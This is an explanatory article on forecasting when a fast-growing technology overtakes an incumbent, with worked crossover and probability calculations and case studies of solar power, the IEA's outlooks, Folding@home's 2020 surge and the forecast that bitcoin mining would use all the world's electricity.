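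For forecasts made at 5% diffusion, the median forecast was typically within a factor of two of the actual figure, in some cases up to a century ahead. This describes the median error, so many individual forecasts missed by more. While the hypothetical niche technology from the first section is still gaining on its incumbent at 37% a year, an error of a factor of two moves the predicted crossover by about two years. Near the technology's ceiling, the same error can determine whether the forecast shows a crossover at all.

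Other curves did worse overall. The logistic had larger errors however far ahead it forecast. The Gompertz was slightly more accurate in the short term, but its long-range forecasts were systematically too low and far too confident. The researchers were puzzled that forecasts of the period around 60% diffusion were less accurate than forecasts of the final level. They suspect that the model doesn't fully match the real process and that the starting ranges also contribute.

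The team also checked calibration, meaning whether outcomes given a 90% probability happened about 90% of the time. The forecasts came close, but their ranges were too narrow at the upper end, so the researchers widened them. They chose the amount of widening from the same backtest, so a few unusual technologies could have determined it, but leaving out each technology in turn made almost no difference. On simulated data that followed their model exactly, the method needed virtually no widening, so the adjustment corrects for a real mismatch between the model and history.

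The test is less strict than a real forecast because the common curve shape and the starting ranges came from the full histories of the same 120 technologies, although the researchers think this makes the results look only slightly better. A more serious limitation is that they included only successful technologies, those that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceiling. The factor of two therefore applies to niches that go on to complete an S-curve, and early on nobody can tell whether a niche will do that, stall after a few good years, or disappear.

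The starting points are also known only in hindsight, because a forecaster can't know that a niche is at 5% of its ceiling without knowing the ceiling. Using the method, the team estimated that solar power was at anywhere from 0.3% to 14% of its eventual level. The model also uses only the technology's own past growth, so improvements in the incumbent affect the forecast only after they have slowed the niche's growth.

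### Hindcasts of newer technologies

Tests on technologies that are still growing avoid part of this selection problem, because nobody yet knows how they will end. In *Probabilistic projections of granular energy technology diffusion at subnational level*, Zielonka, Wen and Trutnevyte (2023) backtested projections for solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars in 2,148 Swiss municipalities. They used data from 2000 to 2021, fitting 12 kinds of S-curve to the early years and comparing the results with later years, up to ten years ahead for solar panels and heat pumps and up to four for electric cars.

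Single fitted curves tended to level off too soon, as they did in Wagenvoort's simulations, and this happened even in near-term forecasts. Taking the median of the curves from municipalities with similar histories was more accurate for all three technologies and every type of curve. Pooling partly corrects a low ceiling fitted to one place's data when the curves of similar places have higher ceilings.

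Bertalanffy and Richards curves did better on average than the logistic, Gompertz and Bass curves, but no model was best everywhere, so Zielonka and colleagues combined them, giving more weight to those with better records. More flexible curves, which allow for two bursts of growth, often gave forecast ranges too wide to be useful. The better simple curves sometimes gave ranges too narrow to include the real values. Jakhmola and colleagues preferred the logistic because it fitted completed curves better than its closest alternatives, so the choice of curve remains open.

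A technology that has barely reached the market has no useful growth history of its own. In *Growth projections of hydrogen electrolysis worldwide*, Zielonka, Greene and colleagues studied machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. They borrowed growth patterns from older technologies with similar buyers, complexity or material needs. To test the approach, they forecast the growth of solar panels and onshore wind turbines from such analogues, without using either technology's own growth data.

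This kind of forecast requires a guess at the ceiling. In one set of tests, the researchers assumed that a technology takes off at 0.1% of its ceiling, and in another at 5%. For the same starting size, the first assumption implies a ceiling fifty times higher. They report that their electrolysis projections depend heavily on these settings, on the choice of older technologies and on which planned projects go ahead. Older technologies can replace missing data about how fast a new one might grow, but its ceiling remains mostly an assumption.

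### From a date to a probability

A single crossover date doesn't show this uncertainty. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) presents a method that can turn the date into a probability. The method was designed for the costs of technologies, so using it for their sizes is an adaptation.

Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a constant average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year permanently shifts the path instead of being followed by a return to the old trend line. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks and the forecaster estimates the drift from *m* past yearly changes, the variance of the forecast error after *T* years is

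*σ*²(*T* + *T*²/*m*)

The *T* in the bracket comes from future shocks, each of which adds *σ*² to the variance. The *T*²/*m* comes from error in the estimated drift. An average of *m* noisy changes has a variance of *σ*²/*m*. The forecaster applies the same mistaken drift every year, so after *T* years the error is *T* times as large and its variance *T*² times as large. With five past changes, the two terms are equal five years ahead. At 15 years, error in the drift makes up three quarters of the total variance.

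Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, using five past changes at a time to make more than 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast in the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so shocks cancel out less than they would if they were independent. They added a correction for this, and a second one because a forecaster with little data also has to estimate *σ*.

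The same method can forecast a crossover, with the niche's size relative to the incumbent's in place of cost. If *d* is the niche's log growth rate minus the incumbent's, and *G* is the incumbent's current size divided by the niche's, then the niche's expected log lead after *T* years is *dT* − ln(*G*). Dividing this lead by the standard deviation of the forecast error gives a z-score, which a normal distribution converts into the probability that the niche will be ahead.

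In the first section's example, the gap is 100 and the growth rates are 40% and 2%, so *d* is 0.317. After 15 years, the expected lead is 0.317 × 15 − 4.605, or 0.15. If *σ* is 0.2 and *m* is 5, the variance is 0.04 × (15 + 45) = 2.4, so the standard deviation is 1.55. The niche's expected lead is therefore 0.1 standard deviations, which gives it a 54% chance of being larger than the incumbent. After 20 years, the expected lead is 1.74, the standard deviation is 2.0, and the chance is 81%.

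| Years ahead | Chance that the niche is larger, basic formula | With both of Farmer and Lafond's corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 19% |
| 15 | 54% | 53% |
| 20 | 81% | 73% |
| 30 | 95% | 87% |

The chance of overtaking is exactly even at 14.5 years, the date given by the crossover formula, however noisy the data are. Noise affects how quickly the chance rises on either side of that date. In this example, the chance passes 10% after about ten years and 90% after about 24. In Farmer and Lafond's own illustration, solar panels became about 10% cheaper a year, while an imagined rival started at a third of their price and had no price trend. The odds were even after about 11 years at all three levels of noise they tried for the rival.

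Longer records help if growth is steady. With 20 past changes instead of five, the 20-year probability from the basic formula rises from 81% to 91%. In Farmer and Lafond's tests, cost forecasts kept improving as the number of past yearly changes used rose from four to 16. They found much the same with up to 35, though only five technologies had records that long. But a niche's growth usually slows as it gets larger, so older data on its size describe a faster stage that has ended, and including them can make the forecast too optimistic.

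The formula doesn't limit growth, so the probability in this example approaches 100% if the forecaster looks far enough ahead. This is a smaller problem for costs, which can keep falling for decades. Farmer and Lafond warn that production seems more likely than cost to depart systematically from an exponential trend. The table's probabilities for sizes are best read as the chance of overtaking if the niche's average growth doesn't slow.

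### Fast growth is partly luck

The calculation also assumes that the measured growth rate is as likely to be too low as too high. This is reasonable for a niche chosen at random, but people usually forecast crossovers for niches they noticed because of their unusually fast growth. Luck probably contributed to that growth, so later growth will tend to be closer to the average, an effect called regression to the mean.

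Suppose 20 niches all have a true growth rate of 25% a year, with the same yearly noise of 0.2 as before. After five years their measured growth rates will differ purely by chance, and the fastest will on average appear to have grown about 48% a year. A forecaster who picks that niche, with a gap of 100 and an incumbent growing 2% a year, will calculate a crossover in about 12 years, when at the true growth rate it would take about 23. The forecast is wrong even if the niche keeps growing at its true rate.

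Real niches do differ in their true growth rates, so the fastest one is usually both fast and lucky. The correction is to move the measured rate part of the way towards the average for similar niches, and to move it further when the data are noisier. Suppose that true log growth rates among comparable niches average 0.16, close to the typical early rate implied by the data of Greene and colleagues, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Five years of data with noise of 0.2 give a measured average with a standard error of 0.089. The best estimate then keeps

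0.1² / (0.1² + 0.089²) = 0.56

of the difference between the measured rate and the average. A measured growth rate of 40%, or 0.336 in logarithms, becomes 0.16 + 0.56 × 0.176, or 0.258, which is growth of about 29% a year. The crossover moves from 14.5 years to about 19. If the niche had kept up the same average growth for ten years instead of five, the estimate would be 33% and the crossover about 17 years away.

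The average of 0.16 is only a rough guide, because it comes from successful technologies of all ages. A forecaster who compares a niche with the wrong group will adjust its growth rate by the wrong amount. The Bayesian method in the 120-technology backtest makes a similar adjustment automatically, because its starting assumptions make extreme growth rates unlikely unless the data strongly support them.

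Two of Farmer and Lafond's findings suggest that the problem is real. First, technologies whose costs fell faster also had noisier costs, and their fitted line gives a *σ* of about 0.26 for a yearly change of 0.317. If sizes behave similarly, the growth rates of the fastest niches are also the hardest to measure. Second, they dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies for showing no clear improvement, and over the longest forecasts the remaining technologies improved slightly less than predicted. This is consistent with regression to the mean, though there is little evidence at that range.

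Correcting for luck changes the probabilities more than the dates might suggest. With growth estimated at 29% and the same yearly noise, the chance that the niche is ahead after 15 years falls from 54% to 21%, and after 20 years from 81% to 54%. These figures assume that no ceiling stops the niche before it overtakes the incumbent. If the forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the ceiling is well above the incumbent's size, the 20-year figure drops to about 32%. The forecaster can't get that 60% from the niche's own early data and has to base it on what happened to similar niches in the past.

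## Solar power and the forecasts that missed its rise

Solar power is a recent example of a small technology nearly catching up with an established one. In 2015 the world's solar panels generated 256 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) of electricity, about a tenth of what nuclear reactors generated. In 2025 they generated 2,778 TWh, according to *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by the energy think tank Ember. That is nearly an elevenfold rise, or 27% a year. Solar passed wind in 2025 and almost equalled nuclear, which generated 2,812 TWh by Ember's count (Lempriere, 2026, *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’*).

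Solar's growth hardly slowed over the decade. It averaged 27% a year from 2015 to 2022 and 28% from 2022 to 2025, and the 30% rise in 2025 was the fastest in eight years. Yearly additions rose from 479 TWh in 2024 to 636 TWh in 2025, although Kramer and Haigh's rule implies they should have levelled off once solar supplied about 1% of the world's energy.

### When solar passed nuclear

Ember expects solar to pass nuclear in 2026, but other sources date the crossover to 2025. *Weltweite Stromherstellung* ("Worldwide electricity generation"; Janzing, 2026) cites the World Nuclear Industry Status Report, an annual review led by the consultant Mycle Schneider, which has 2,783 TWh of solar and 2,703 TWh of nuclear for 2025. Ember's solar figure is almost identical, but its nuclear figure is 4% higher, probably because it includes the electricity that nuclear plants use themselves. Reactors use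 roughly that share for pumps and other equipment, and *Nuclear power’s quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight* (Green, 2026) describes the 2,703 TWh as net output, which excludes it. The nuclear industry's own total, in World Nuclear News' *Fresh record set for nuclear generation in 2025* (2026), is 2,702 TWh, which also puts solar ahead in 2025.

The two sources differ by about two months on when solar caught up with nuclear. Solar is growing 30% a year and nuclear about 1%, so solar gains roughly 2% on nuclear every month. Solar's 12-month total matched nuclear's in about mid-November 2025 by the status report's figures, and in about mid-January 2026 by Ember's.

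*Solar surpasses nuclear power globally for first time* (Bellini, 2026) reports that solar's monthly generation first exceeded nuclear's in April 2025, a month after wind's did, and that both were ahead of nuclear in March, April and May 2026. Solar supplied more than 10% of the world's electricity in the first half of 2026, according to *Battery boom brings round-the-clock solar closer, Ember says* (Sánchez Molina, 2026), while nuclear's share in 2025 was about 9%. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises governments on energy, expects solar to add about 600 TWh in 2026, according to *Global electricity demand to accelerate as renewables become largest electricity source* (Xinhua, 2026). That would take solar to about 3,380 TWh, which is more than nuclear generates by any of the available figures.

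### Why solar kept growing

Solar grew for so long mainly because it kept getting cheaper, and it got cheaper partly because it grew. For many products, the cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production, the number of units ever made, doubles. Economists call this an experience curve, or Wright's law:

cost = *aQ*^(−*w*)

Here *Q* is cumulative production, *a* is the cost of the first unit and *w* sets how quickly the cost falls. Each doubling of *Q* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*). For solar panels *w* is about 0.32, so each doubling makes them about 20% cheaper.

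Under the formula, prices fall steadily when production grows steadily. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) assumed in its solar forecast that cumulative production would keep growing at a log rate of 32% a year. At that rate, production would double about every 2.2 years and panels would get about 10% cheaper each year. The researchers acknowledged that most experts expected solar's growth to slow, because its output varies with the weather and electricity was hard to store. Solar output has since grown somewhat more slowly than they assumed, at a log rate of about 24% a year.

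By 2023 the world had 40 times as much solar capacity as in 2010 (Evans and Viisainen, 2024, *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*). That is more than five doublings, which would make panels about 70% cheaper if each doubling cut prices by about 20%. They actually got more than 80% cheaper, partly because Chinese manufacturers built more factories than they needed and sold at very low margins. It is hard to prove that production caused the fall, because when production grows at a steady rate, an experience curve and a simple yearly price decline fit the data about equally well. Some of the savings also came from research and from the chip industry.

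Solar panels are also small and identical, so their makers get a lot of practice. The world added 647 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2025, or about 1.3 billion 500-watt panels. In the same year, four nuclear reactors joined the grid and seven closed. Buyers can start with a single roof, whereas a reactor costs billions before it generates any electricity. Greene and colleagues found the same advantage for small, standardised products across many technologies.

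Solar could not have started down its experience curve without buyers who paid far more than the market price of electricity. The first were satellite operators and owners of remote equipment. Governments later supported solar too. Japan subsidised rooftop panels in the 1990s, and from 2000 a German law guaranteed owners a high fixed price for their solar power for 20 years. These programmes could end abruptly. Spain capped its programme in 2008, and new installations there almost stopped. But world installations grew in 2009 because other countries were expanding their own programmes. Falling prices later reduced solar's need for subsidies. According to the IEA's 2024 outlook, new solar and onshore wind projects were cheaper than new fossil-fuel plants almost everywhere.

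Chinese companies built factories to supply the subsidised European market, and from 2011 a national subsidy gave them a large market at home. China now makes more than 80% of the world's panels and accounted for more than half of the growth in solar generation in 2025. In *Renewables and nuclear keep growing and setting records*, the IEA expects China to add 320 to 360 TWh of solar generation a year until 2030, no more than the 360 TWh it added in 2025.

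### The IEA's record

The IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook* contains scenarios for energy use decades ahead. For about 20 years, its main scenarios greatly underestimated solar. The outlooks from 2002 to 2010 projected that the world would add 1 to 5 GW of solar capacity in 2015, but it added 50 GW, according to *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), an article by Unearthed, Greenpeace's journalism unit. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) describes a main scenario in which yearly additions slowly declined until 2035.

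| Edition of the outlook | Main scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 to 2010 | 1 to 5 GW added in 2015 | 50 GW |
| 2015 | 1,405 GW installed by 2050 | 1,610 GW by 2023 |
| 2018 | Yearly additions fall to 90 GW by 2035 | 647 GW added in 2025 |
| 2024 | Solar passes nuclear in 2026 | 2025 or 2026, depending on the count |

Edition after edition, the outlooks projected that yearly solar installations would stay near their current level. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, by the energy researcher Koomey, discusses a well-known chart by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares each outlook with the real figures. When installations rose, the next edition started from the higher level and again projected almost no growth.

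Retrospective studies have found that the IEA's outlooks underestimated solar. One review going back to 1993 found vast underestimates even in the most progressive scenarios, according to pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025). In a study of the outlooks from 2000 to 2020, Teske concluded that the IEA also overestimated the future role of fossil fuels, nuclear power and carbon capture.

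The IEA replies that critics misunderstand the outlook's purpose. It told the German broadcaster DW that the outlook contains "scenarios, not forecasts or predictions", based on actual government policies. According to pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*, the agency's director, Fatih Birol, said in 2015 that the IEA takes government support as it stands on the day of the projection, and that 95% of its renewable projections, those for hydropower and wind, had been "on the dot". The agency also publishes a separate five-year forecast for renewables.

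The reply is partly right. A scenario that assumes today's policies isn't wrong just because governments later adopt stronger ones, as many did after the Paris climate agreement of 2015. But policy explains only part of the error. Even under unchanged policies, panels would have kept getting cheaper as long as people kept buying them, and lower prices would have attracted more buyers. Installations could therefore stay flat for 20 years only if costs stopped falling or buyers ignored the decline. Policy changes are also unlikely to explain all of an error that recurred in the same direction for about two decades.

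Readers also use the scenarios as forecasts, whatever the IEA intends. The solar advocate Hans-Josef Fell, a former member of the German parliament, told DW that the scenarios discouraged governments from supporting renewables by making them look too expensive and too slow to expand. If he is right, the scenarios may have delayed the growth of renewables, although nobody has measured the effect.

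Recent projections have done better over short periods. In 2025 the IEA forecast that renewables would pass coal that year or the next, depending on the weather and the economy (IEA, *Supply*), which was about right. But its long-range scenarios still show fairly flat yearly additions. In the 2025 outlook, solar grows 344% by 2035 if governments carry out their stated policies, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA*. That means adding an average of about 670 TWh a year from 2024, barely more than solar added in 2025. The assumption may be right this time, since Jakhmola and colleagues found that growth in many countries settles into a steady yearly amount. But the IEA has made it many times before, and solar kept accelerating.

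### What the formula would have predicted

A forecaster in 2015 could have ignored the scenarios and used the crossover formula. Solar generated about 33 TWh in 2010 and 256 TWh in 2015, so it had grown by an average of 51% a year. Nuclear generated about 2,570 TWh in 2015, ten times as much as solar, and wasn't growing. The formula gives

ln(2,570/256) / ln(1.51) = 5.6 years

which puts the crossover around 2021. Solar actually took about ten years. The date isn't sensitive to the inputs, since changing the 2010 solar figure or the 2015 nuclear figure by 5% moves it by less than two months.

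The formula's forecast was too early because growth had already slowed. Solar output roughly doubled in 2011 but grew only about 29% in 2015, and the five-year average gave as much weight to the first year as to the last. The table compares other forecasts that could have been made in 2015.

| Forecast made from 2015 data | Assumed solar growth a year | Years until solar passes nuclear |
|---|---|---|
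| Average growth from 2010 to 2015 | 51% | 5.6 |
| The same, moved towards the average for other technologies | 35% | 7.7 |
| Growth in 2015 alone | 29% | 9.0 |
| IEA main scenario | | More than 35 |
| Actual result | 27% | About 10 |

The second row uses the correction for luck from the previous section, which removes about half of the error. The third row comes closest, but only because growth in 2015 happened to be near the average of the following decade. The same method would have failed in 2011, because that year's growth implied a crossover around 2017.

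The IEA row is calculated from the 2015 outlook. Solar panels generate about 1.2 TWh a year for each gigawatt installed, so the 1,405 GW in that scenario would have generated about 1,700 TWh in 2050, well below nuclear's output in 2015. Anyone relying on the scenario would have concluded that solar wouldn't pass nuclear in the first half of the century. The simple formula was off by more than four years, and the scenario by more than 25.

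Solar is only one case, and an unusually favourable one for extrapolation. Nuclear was only ten times as large as solar and was stagnant, and solar's growth stopped slowing soon after 2015. People now choose solar to test extrapolation because solar succeeded.

### Did renewables overtake coal in 2025?

In April 2026 Ember announced that renewables had overtaken coal as the world's largest source of electricity, generating 10,730 TWh in 2025 to coal's 10,476 TWh. According to Axios' *Solar power drives a renewables inflection point*, the IEA still had coal slightly ahead, with both at about 34% of the total. Ember found that coal generation had fallen 0.6%, while the IEA found a very slight rise.

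These differences are normal for world totals, because statisticians have to estimate recent output for countries that report late or incompletely. They affect the crossover date only because renewables and coal are so close. Renewables lead coal by 2.4% in Ember's data and grow about 8% a year, so a disagreement of two or three percent moves the crossover by about four months. The IEA expects renewables to pass coal in 2026. For the same reason, Ember found that solar overtook wind in 2025, while the IEA expected this in 2026.

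A larger problem is that the comparison sets a group of technologies against a single fuel. "Renewables" combines hydropower, wind, solar, bioenergy and some smaller sources. Hydropower is still the largest part of the group, and most of its dams are decades old. Coal remains the largest single source, with almost four times the output of solar. Renewables had also been ahead of coal in 1919, when they were mostly hydropower and the world used 300 times less electricity. Forecasters can make almost any crossover come earlier by counting more technologies as part of the niche.

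### When solar might pass coal

Coal generates 3.8 times as much electricity as solar. The dates below assume that coal generation falls 0.9% a year, the IEA's forecast for 2026 to 2030.

| Solar's growth after 2025 | First full year ahead of coal |
|---|---|
| 30% a year, as in 2025 | 2030 |
| 27% a year, the ten-year average | 2031 |
| Log growth shrinks by a tenth each year | 2033 |
| 636 TWh added every year, as in 2025 | 2036 |
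| Log growth shrinks by a fifth each year | 2056 |

In the last row, solar levels off at about 7,900 TWh, three quarters of coal's present output, and passes coal only because coal keeps declining. If coal's output stayed constant, solar would never pass it with log growth that shrank by more than about 17% a year.

The first two rows are possible only if solar soon starts replacing existing power plants. Solar met 75% of the growth in world electricity demand in 2025, so it has mostly supplied new demand. The IEA expects demand to grow by about 1,050 TWh a year until 2027. If solar grew 30% a year, it would add about 1,400 TWh in 2028, more than the likely growth in demand, and would have to replace existing plants from then on. It would also need more storage, because panels generate most of their power around midday. Batteries installed in 2025 could move 14% of that year's new solar generation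 to other hours, and Ember estimates 34% for 2026.

Published forecasts lie between the extremes. The IEA's five-year forecast puts coal at 27% of the world's electricity in 2030 and solar at 15%. Its 2024 outlook had solar passing gas in 2031 and coal by 2033. The 2033 date depended partly on coal generation falling 34% by 2035. With that decline, solar would pass coal around 2034 even if it added only 600 TWh a year. The 2025 outlook raised its near-term figures for coal use by about 6%, and expensive gas could keep coal plants running longer.

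The early to mid-2030s therefore seem the most likely time for the crossover. It would happen then if solar's growth slows moderately, or if solar stops accelerating and coal declines faster than the IEA now expects. A crossover before 2030 would require solar to grow faster than it did in 2025, while one after 2040 would require solar's growth to slow sharply and the coal industry to hardly shrink.

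Forecasts for 2050 differ far more. Wagenvoort's method, tested on 120 mature technologies, gives a median of about 80,000 TWh of solar a year, with a 90% range from 13,000 to 470,000. The median is comparable to all the useful energy the world consumes today and higher than in nearly all the scenarios in the latest assessment by the UN's climate panel. Reaching it would take growth averaging 14% a year for 25 years, about half the recent rate. The top of the range is about 15 times the world's present electricity output, so solar's own history does little to limit a forecast that far ahead. The method doesn't give high forecasts for every technology. Its median for wind is about 5,000 TWh, lower than in many of the UN panel's scenarios.

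Jakhmola and colleagues' median is far lower, at 20.8% of world electricity in 2050. If the world used twice as much electricity by then, solar would generate about 13,000 TWh, the bottom of Wagenvoort's range. Their median for 2030, 12.3%, already looks too low. Solar supplied 8.7% of world electricity in 2025, up 1.8 percentage points in a year, and at that pace it would reach 12.3% in 2027.

Many published scenarios lie between these two medians. Resources for the Future's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* compares a number of them, and in most, wind and solar together supply more than half of the world's electricity by 2050, up from nearly 15% in 2024. The researchers expect that sustaining recent growth will probably require continued government support. Even the low end of Wagenvoort's range is above coal's present output, so on that forecast solar would very probably pass coal before 2050.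 At the low end of Jakhmola and colleagues' range, solar supplies about 10% of the world's electricity in 2050, little more than it does now, and coal could still be ahead of it.

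## Volunteer computing and cryptocurrency

Solar power grew at a similar pace for a decade, which helped forecasters who extended its trend. Volunteer computing and bitcoin mining grew in bursts, sometimes doubling within weeks, and forecasts that extended those bursts failed. Volunteer networks depend on public goodwill, and bitcoin miners depend on the price of bitcoin.

### How volunteer computing works

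In volunteer computing, people let scientists use their computers when they are idle. The best-known project, SETI@home, began in 1999 at the University of California, Berkeley, and searched radio telescope recordings for signals from other civilisations. Volunteers installed a program that fetched a piece of data from a central server, analysed it and sent back the result. According to *SETI@home* (2025), a paper by the project's team, volunteers at first had to install a new version each time the analysis changed. In 2005 the project moved to BOINC, a Berkeley platform that updates programs automatically and lets people divide their computer's time between several projects.

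*BOINC* (Anderson, 2019) describes the volunteer computing platform of that name, whose development Anderson led. A volunteer's computer periodically requests jobs from a project's server and runs them at the lowest priority, so the owner barely notices. Scientists can't trust strangers' machines to calculate correctly, so the server sends each job to two unrelated computers and accepts the answer if their results agree. If they disagree, it sends the job to a third. Checking every job this way would halve the network's useful capacity, so BOINC only occasionally checks machines with a long record of correct results.

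Volunteer computing is very cheap for scientists because volunteers buy the computers and pay for the electricity. Anderson puts the cost of running a large project at about $100,000 a year. Such a project averages about 1 petaFLOP/s, or 10^15 FLOPs (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) per second. Renting that capacity from Amazon would have cost $42 million a year. But volunteer computing only suits work that splits into many independent jobs, and it does poorly on calculations whose parts must constantly exchange data.

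In the early 2000s, volunteer computing was ahead of supercomputers, and some researchers expected its lead to grow. *HEP@Home*, a paper about using BOINC for particle physics, compared SETI@home's 60 teraFLOP/s (0.06 petaFLOP/s), from about a million computers, with 12 teraFLOP/s for one large supercomputer. The comparison favored volunteer computing, because the fastest supercomputer in mid-2004, Japan's Earth Simulator, ran at 36 teraFLOP/s.

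SETI@home lost its lead instead. By late 2018 its speed had grown about 17-fold, to roughly 1 petaFLOP/s, while that of the fastest supercomputer had grown about 4,000-fold. Anderson counted about 700,000 active devices in volunteer projects, with a combined speed of 93 petaFLOP/s. Summit, an American supercomputer, then ran at 143.5 petaFLOP/s. Home computers had become far faster since 2004, but all the projects together had fewer machines than SETI@home alone once had.

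Anderson also estimated how large volunteer computing could become. Consumers owned more than 2 billion desktop and laptop computers, with a combined peak of 6,000 exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP/s is 1,000 petaFLOP/s). Studies had found that 5 to 10% of people who learn about volunteer computing take part, and that their computers are available about 60% of the time. Multiplying these figures gives 180 to 360 exaFLOP/s, or 2,000 to 4,000 times the actual total. Each number is plausible, but most people never hear about volunteer computing, and the people in those studies were probably more interested than average.

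### Folding@home's surge

Folding@home, which simulates how proteins fold and move, is the largest volunteer project so far. According to *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (2009), one processor needed a day to simulate about a nanosecond of a protein's motion when the project began, so a few microseconds would have taken decades. The project's researchers found ways to divide a long simulation into short ones that run independently. They launched the network in October 2000, and in about a year more than 40,000 people contributed 10,000 processor-years of computing.

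Folding@home first overtook supercomputers in 2007, after Sony let owners of its PlayStation 3 console join. That September it became the first computing system to pass 1 petaFLOP/s. The first supercomputer reached that speed in 2008, and supercomputers later pulled well ahead again. At the beginning of March 2020, Folding@home ran at 98.7 petaFLOP/s and the supercomputer Summit at 149, according to HotHardware's *Folding@home Flexes 470 PetaFLOPS Compute, Surpassing Top Supercomputers In COVID-19 Research Push*.

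Folding@home then switched to simulating the proteins of the new coronavirus. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021) report in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* that it grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in less than three months. They think volunteering attracted people who otherwise felt helpless. It was also easy, because anyone with a computer could join from home within minutes.

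| Date in 2020 | Throughput in petaFLOP/s | What the project counted |
|---|---|---|
| Start of March | 99 | Operations as each chip performs them |
| About three weeks later | 470 | The same |
| Late March | 1,500 | Operations an ordinary processor would need for the same work |
| Mid-April | 2,430 | The same |
| Peak, recounted for the 2021 paper | 1,010 | Only devices active within three days, at cautious speeds |

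Epoch AI puts Folding@home's peak at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than the 500 largest supercomputers combined, which totaled about 1.65 × 10^18 FLOP/s on the latest official list. Folding@home announced the milestone on 13 April. Epoch AI uses Folding@home and bitcoin to estimate how far decentralized AI training could grow.

The size of the lead depends on how the operations are counted. Graphics chips can perform some operations, such as square roots, in one step where an ordinary processor needs several, and Folding@home's website counted each of these as several operations. When the site showed 1,500 petaFLOP/s, the figure without this conversion was about half that. The website also included every device that had returned work in the previous 50 days, according to AnandTech's *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale*, so a volunteer who tried the program once in March was still counted in April.

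Zimmerman and colleagues counted only Folding@home devices that took part during a three-day window, and assumed that each was slower than a card released before 2015. Their estimate was 1.01 exaFLOP/s, five times Summit's theoretical peak and more than the 100 largest supercomputers combined, but less than the 500 largest combined. The claim that Folding@home overtook the largest supercomputer is therefore solid, but whether it overtook all 500 depends on how its speed is estimated.

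The comparison also overstates Folding@home's power in other ways. Supercomputers qualify for the list by solving one large problem whose parts have to communicate, which a million home computers could not do at any useful speed. Much of the network's capacity was idle because it was growing too fast for the researchers to supply enough work, as Tom's Hardware's *Folding@Home Now More Powerful Than Top 500 Supercomputers Combined* (2020) explains. Results were arriving at about 6 terabytes an hour, so staff had to move data off the servers before they could set up new projects.

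The surge faded because lockdowns ended, vaccines arrived and news coverage turned to other subjects, while volunteers were still paying for the electricity. By the middle of the decade, the project's statistics showed only tens of petaFLOP/s, around 1% of the peak and less than at the start of March 2020. Supercomputers kept improving, and in 2022 Frontier, in Tennessee, passed 1 exaFLOP/s.

In the first three weeks of March, Folding@home's throughput doubled about every eight or nine days. At that rate it would have passed 100 exaFLOP/s by the end of May. Instead, it briefly exceeded that of some of the world's largest machines and then fell. A forecast could have correctly predicted when it would overtake those machines and still have given a misleading picture of the following years.

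### The forecast that bitcoin would use all the world's electricity

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank. Computers called miners compete to add each new block of transactions to a shared record by guessing the answer to a puzzle, and the winner receives new coins plus the fees that users pay. Every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, the network adjusts the puzzle's difficulty so that miners find a block about every ten minutes. Adding more miners therefore produces hardly any extra coins but uses more electricity.

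In November 2017 the price-comparison site Power Compare published a forecast of Bitcoin mining's electricity use, based on an index by Digiconomist, a website run by the Dutch economist Alex de Vries. Guru3D's *Bitcoin Mining Now Consuming More Electricity Than 159 Countries* (2017) reports that miners were using 29.05 TWh a year, or 0.13% of the world's consumption, and that their use had risen 29.98% in a month. If that growth continued, they would use all the world's electricity by February 2020. According to Big Think, the forecast had them passing U.S. consumption in July 2019.

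The crossover formula gives almost the same answer. The gap was about 770, and

ln(770) / ln(1.2998) = 25 months

which points to the end of 2019. Jezard (2017), in *In 2020 Bitcoin will consume more power than the world does today*, a World Economic Forum article, assumed growth of 25% a month and also arrived at 2020. In December Newsweek ran a headline that replaced "electricity" with "energy", which made the claim about five times larger.

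Bitcoin mining used an estimated 67 TWh in 2020, according to FXStreet's *Bitcoin's power consumption this year has already surpassed all of 2020's* (2021). That was about a quarter of one percent of the world's electricity, so the forecast was more than 300 times too high.

One month of data was far too little for a forecast, since growth of 30% a month compounds to 23-fold in a year. Koomey's *Talking Sense About Bitcoin Electricity Use* compares two series that both show about fourfold growth between late February 2017 and mid-January 2018, or 14% a month. At that rate the crossover would have come in early 2022. In May 2018, Mother Jones' *New Study of Bitcoin's Energy Use Makes You Libertarian Nerds Look Even Worse Than Usual* reported growth of 20% a month and a new crossover date of January 2021, almost a year later than the forecast made six months before.

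De Vries estimated the index's electricity figures rather than measuring them, by assuming that miners spend 60% of their revenue on power and pay 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The index therefore tended to follow bitcoin's price, which rose by roughly a third in the month that Power Compare used. Power Compare's forecast in effect assumed that the price would keep rising at that rate for more than two years. The price fell 80% between December 2017 and December 2018.

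Koomey preferred estimates less than half as high, based on the machines miners actually use. He also pointed out that similar forecasts had failed before. In the mid-1990s, internet traffic briefly doubled every 100 days, and investors who expected this to continue paid for far too much fibre-optic cable. For most of the decade, traffic doubled only about once a year. Around 2000, studies funded by the coal industry predicted that computers, which then used about 3% of America's electricity, would soon use half of it.

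### What miners can afford

The reason that bitcoin could not have used the world's electricity is simple. Miners pay for electricity out of what they earn, so their bill can't stay above their revenue for long. If *R* is their yearly revenue and *p* is the price of a unit of electricity, the amount they use, *E*, has a limit:

*E* ≤ *R*/*p*

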